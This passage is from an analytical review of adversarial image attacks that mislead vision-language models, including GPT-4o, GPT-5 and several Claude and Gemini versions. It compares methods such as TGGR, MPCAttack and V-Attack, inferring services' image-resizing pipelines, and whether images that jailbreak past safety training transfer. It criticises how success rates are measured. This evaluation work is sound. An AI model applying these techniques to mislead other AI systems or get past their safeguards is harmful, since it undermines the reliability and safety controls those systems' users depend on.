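The model names are ambiguous. OpenAI released several dated versions of GPT-4o, and "Claude 3.5" could mean either Sonnet or Haiku.

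*Text-Guided Gradient Refinement* (TGGR), by Huang, Luo and colleagues (AAAI 2026), combines two gradients, one that pulls the image towards a target caption and one that pulls it towards a generated picture of that caption. The two often conflict because the generated picture contains details the caption doesn't mention. They pointed in opposing directions for 15.5% of images at the first step and 83.5% near the end of the search. TGGR removes the part of the picture's gradient that opposes the caption's gradient. On GPT-4o, the success rate was 82% with the picture alone, 92% with a simple mixture of the two gradients, and 96% with TGGR.

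Every success rate in the paper is a multiple of 2%. With 200 scored images, the rates could be any multiple of 0.5%, so the pattern suggests that Huang and colleagues scored only 50. If so, 96% is 48 of 50 images, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 87% to 99%, and TGGR's advantage over the simple mixture is only two images.

*Multi-Paradigm Collaborative Adversarial Attack Against Multi-Modal Large Language Models* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) introduced MPCAttack, which combines three kinds of surrogate: CLIP, a small VLM called InternVL3-1B, and DINOv2, an encoder trained on images without captions. Removing CLIP weakened the attack more than removing either of the others.

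V-Attack targets a single object and tries to leave the rest of the scene alone. It changes the value vectors in the encoder's last attention layer, which Nie and colleagues found to hold more information about individual objects than the usual patch features do. They call their score a success rate, but a caption earns 0.5 if it mentions both objects or neither. A score of 0.534 on GPT-5 could therefore mean that 53% of the attacks succeeded completely and the rest failed, or that 7% succeeded completely and 93% earned 0.5.

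### How much depends on the judge

Reported success rates for the same attack can vary widely between papers. AnyAttack, an older method that several of these studies use as a baseline, succeeded on GPT-4o in 42% of cases according to Huang and colleagues and in 0.8% according to Li and colleagues, though both used images from the same competition and a perturbation budget of 16/255. A third paper, *Steal the Patch Size*, reports 36.3% at half that budget.

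The similarity threshold probably explains part of the gap. At 0.3, a reply can pass if it loosely resembles the target. One of the favourable examples in the TGGR paper has the target caption "A close-up of a red fire hydrant with vehicles in the background." The model described industrial valves and yellow hydrants beside a fence. That description is seriously wrong about the original photograph, but it only partly matches the target.

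Measured success also depends on the reference text. On ImageNet photographs, Li and colleagues compared the model's reply with its own description of the target picture. When they switched to Flickr30K, a set of photographs captioned by people, MPCAttack's targeted success fell to between 12.9% and 24.8% on the four closed models. They suggest that a short description can't match everything in five human captions. If so, even a correct description of the unaltered target would fail the Flickr30K test fairly often, and the ImageNet rates may be more accurate. A tester can measure how often this happens by scoring the model's description of the target picture in the same way.

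Untargeted results need a control for ordinary variation in how a model words its descriptions. CoA, an older attack, almost never produced the target description on any closed model. Yet by Li and colleagues' measure, it changed Claude 3.5's description of the original photograph in 36.1% of cases, compared with 5.1% for GPT-5. Claude may be more sensitive to noise, or its wording may vary more. Asking it to describe each unaltered photograph twice would help distinguish these explanations.

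Comparisons within one paper are more reliable because the same judge scores every attack. Li and colleagues ran five targeted attacks on four open and four closed models, and the attacks ranked in the same order on all eight. Results on the open models therefore predicted well which attack would be strongest on the closed ones, but poorly how often it would succeed on a particular closed model. MPCAttack's success rates ranged from 32.5% to 88.7% on the open models and from 8.2% to 88.0% on the closed ones.

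### Do the two groups measure different things?

These findings may differ because the two goals depend on different parts of a VLM. Many vision encoders learn similar features from similar images and captions, so a perturbation that several of them encode as a cat may have the same effect on another. Making a model produce a specified behaviour may instead depend on how its language model responds to a particular set of image tokens, and another model may respond differently.

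The first half of this explanation fits the V-Attack comparison, where performance improved when the attack had to suit several encoders, and the importance of CLIP in MPCAttack. For the second half, Schaeffer and colleagues cite an earlier attempt by Bailey and colleagues to control a model's output with images computed on two VLMs. Those images failed to transfer even though the goal had nothing to do with safety training, which suggests that the obstacle is the specified output and not the safety training.

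However, the attacks more plausibly depend on the projector and the language model together than on the language model alone. Schaeffer and colleagues found that VLMs with the same language model weren't vulnerable to the same images, and sharing a vision encoder didn't make the attacks transfer either. They suspect the projector, which connects the vision encoder to the language model, because the model that resisted even images optimized against eight close relatives differed from them in how its projector was trained.

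They also suggest that the search has too much freedom. A 512 × 512 image can take about 10^2,000,000 different forms, so the search can easily find one that suits the peculiarities of eight models at once without finding anything general. This would explain why attacking eight models took about as many steps as attacking one. But the amount of freedom alone can't explain why the other attacks transfer, because even with a budget of 16/255, a 224 × 224 image has more than 10^200,000 permitted versions. The loss probably matters more, because an embedding loss favours versions that resemble the target picture.

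There is also some evidence that attacks eliciting harmful behaviour partly transfer. Schaeffer and colleagues note that Qi and colleagues' images made other models' text more toxic but didn't fully defeat those models' safety training.

The main weakness of this explanation is that the two groups of studies differ in much more than their goals. Schaeffer and colleagues used a loss on the text output, optimized one image to work for many requests, and ran some searches for tens of thousands of steps. The description studies used embedding losses, computed a new perturbation for each photograph, and stopped after 200 or 300 steps. They also gave credit for replies that only partly matched the target. Any of these differences could account for some of the gap.

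A fairer test would use harmless goals and keep everything else the same. Using one set of photographs, surrogates and target models, the tester would compute two perturbations for each photograph, both with a text loss and the same budget. One would aim for "This is a teapot." and the other for an unrelated sentence of the same length, such as "Good morning to you." If the explanation is right, the teapot perturbation should transfer much better. If both transferred equally well, or neither transferred, the loss or the search would explain the results better than the goal. Adding an embedding loss aimed at a photograph of a teapot would show how much of the difference comes from the loss.

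The low rates on older Claude models are harder to use as evidence. They would make sense if Claude's vision encoder is unlike CLIP, but only Anthropic can check that. Without that check, we could explain any result by attributing every success to shared features and every failure to unshared ones.

### Unknown resizing

Closed services resize uploaded files, usually without documenting how, and a mismatch in resizing can weaken a perturbation, as described earlier.

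*Steal the Patch Size* measures the effect on 1,000 images with a budget of 8/255. The researchers inferred from the models' behaviour that GPT-4o resizes images to 512 × 512 pixels and that Claude 3.7 largely keeps their original size. They then included each pipeline in the search. Success meant that the model named the target class:

| Preprocessing used in the search | GPT-4o | Claude 3.7 |
|---|---|---|
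| Generic | 78.5% | 13.5% |
| Matched to GPT-4o | 86.5% | 4.5% |
| Matched to Claude 3.7 | 62.5% | 18.5% |

Matching the pipeline removed more than a third of the failures on GPT-4o. On Claude it raised the attack success rate by 5 percentage points, but more than 80% of the attacks still failed. Unknown resizing therefore explains only a small part of the gap between the two models, unless the researchers got Claude's pipeline badly wrong.

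The matched searches also optimized the attack to fail on the other model, so the table doesn't isolate the benefit of correct preprocessing. A search without that second objective might have done better on the intended target. The drop from 13.5% to 4.5% on Claude comes from both the second objective and the preprocessing mismatch.

A service's settings can also change the pipeline. OpenAI's API has a "detail" option, and its high setting sends the model extra crops of the image. A perturbation may behave differently at the low and high settings, so a transfer result should state the setting, the model version and the date. Each query is also worth repeating, because these services can give different answers to the same image even at temperature zero.

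### Tests on models of 2026

Newer models have since replaced GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 and Claude 3.5, so an attack's success rate on them doesn't show how current models behave. Once a company withdraws a model, nobody outside the company can repeat the test.

Studies differ on whether attacks do better on GPT-5 or GPT-4o. MPCAttack did better on GPT-5 (88.0% vs. 78.4%), while V-Attack did worse (0.534 vs. 0.668).

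Newer tests suggest that attacks still transfer to closed models. *Adversarial Attacks Against MLLMs via Progressive Resolution Processing and Adaptive Feature Alignment* (May 2026) reports targeted success rates of 69.2% on Claude 4.6 and 76.5% on Claude 4.7, far above the 8.2% on Claude 3.5 and the 13.5% to 18.5% on Claude 3.7. The newer attack may be stronger, or the newer Claude models may use visual features closer to those of the surrogates. The studies also score replies differently. Testing the old and new models with the same images and the same judge would show how much of the increase is due to changes in Claude.

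Jia, Qin and colleagues published the most recent results in October 2026, in *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs*. Their attack matches groups of patches as well as the whole picture, and varies brightness and colour balance during the search. They report that it consistently outperforms earlier transfer attacks on both open and closed models. Their examples show commercial models describing the target picture when asked about an altered image that still looks like the original.

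An attack that beats earlier ones on average may not work on every model. In Li and colleagues' tests, MPCAttack averaged 63% on the four closed models. It reached at least 78% on three of them but only 8.2% on Claude 3.5.

*Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (2026), also from October, shows replies that Claude Sonnet 4.6, a Gemini 3.5 model and a GPT-5 model gave through their ordinary websites. All three described an altered photograph of a panda as a dog. With a picture of a bird, their descriptions only drifted towards metallic or scissor-like features. These examples show that a perturbation can survive a real website's image processing, but there are too few to establish how often that happens. The paper calls the OpenAI model GPT-5 in one place and GPT-5.5 in another, so the version is uncertain.

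These newer tests all concern what a picture seems to show, so they don't contradict Schaeffer and colleagues' finding about safety training. That finding is also getting old, since it comes from open VLMs built on language models such as Llama 2 and Llama 3. A developer of a current closed model would need to repeat the test before relying on it.
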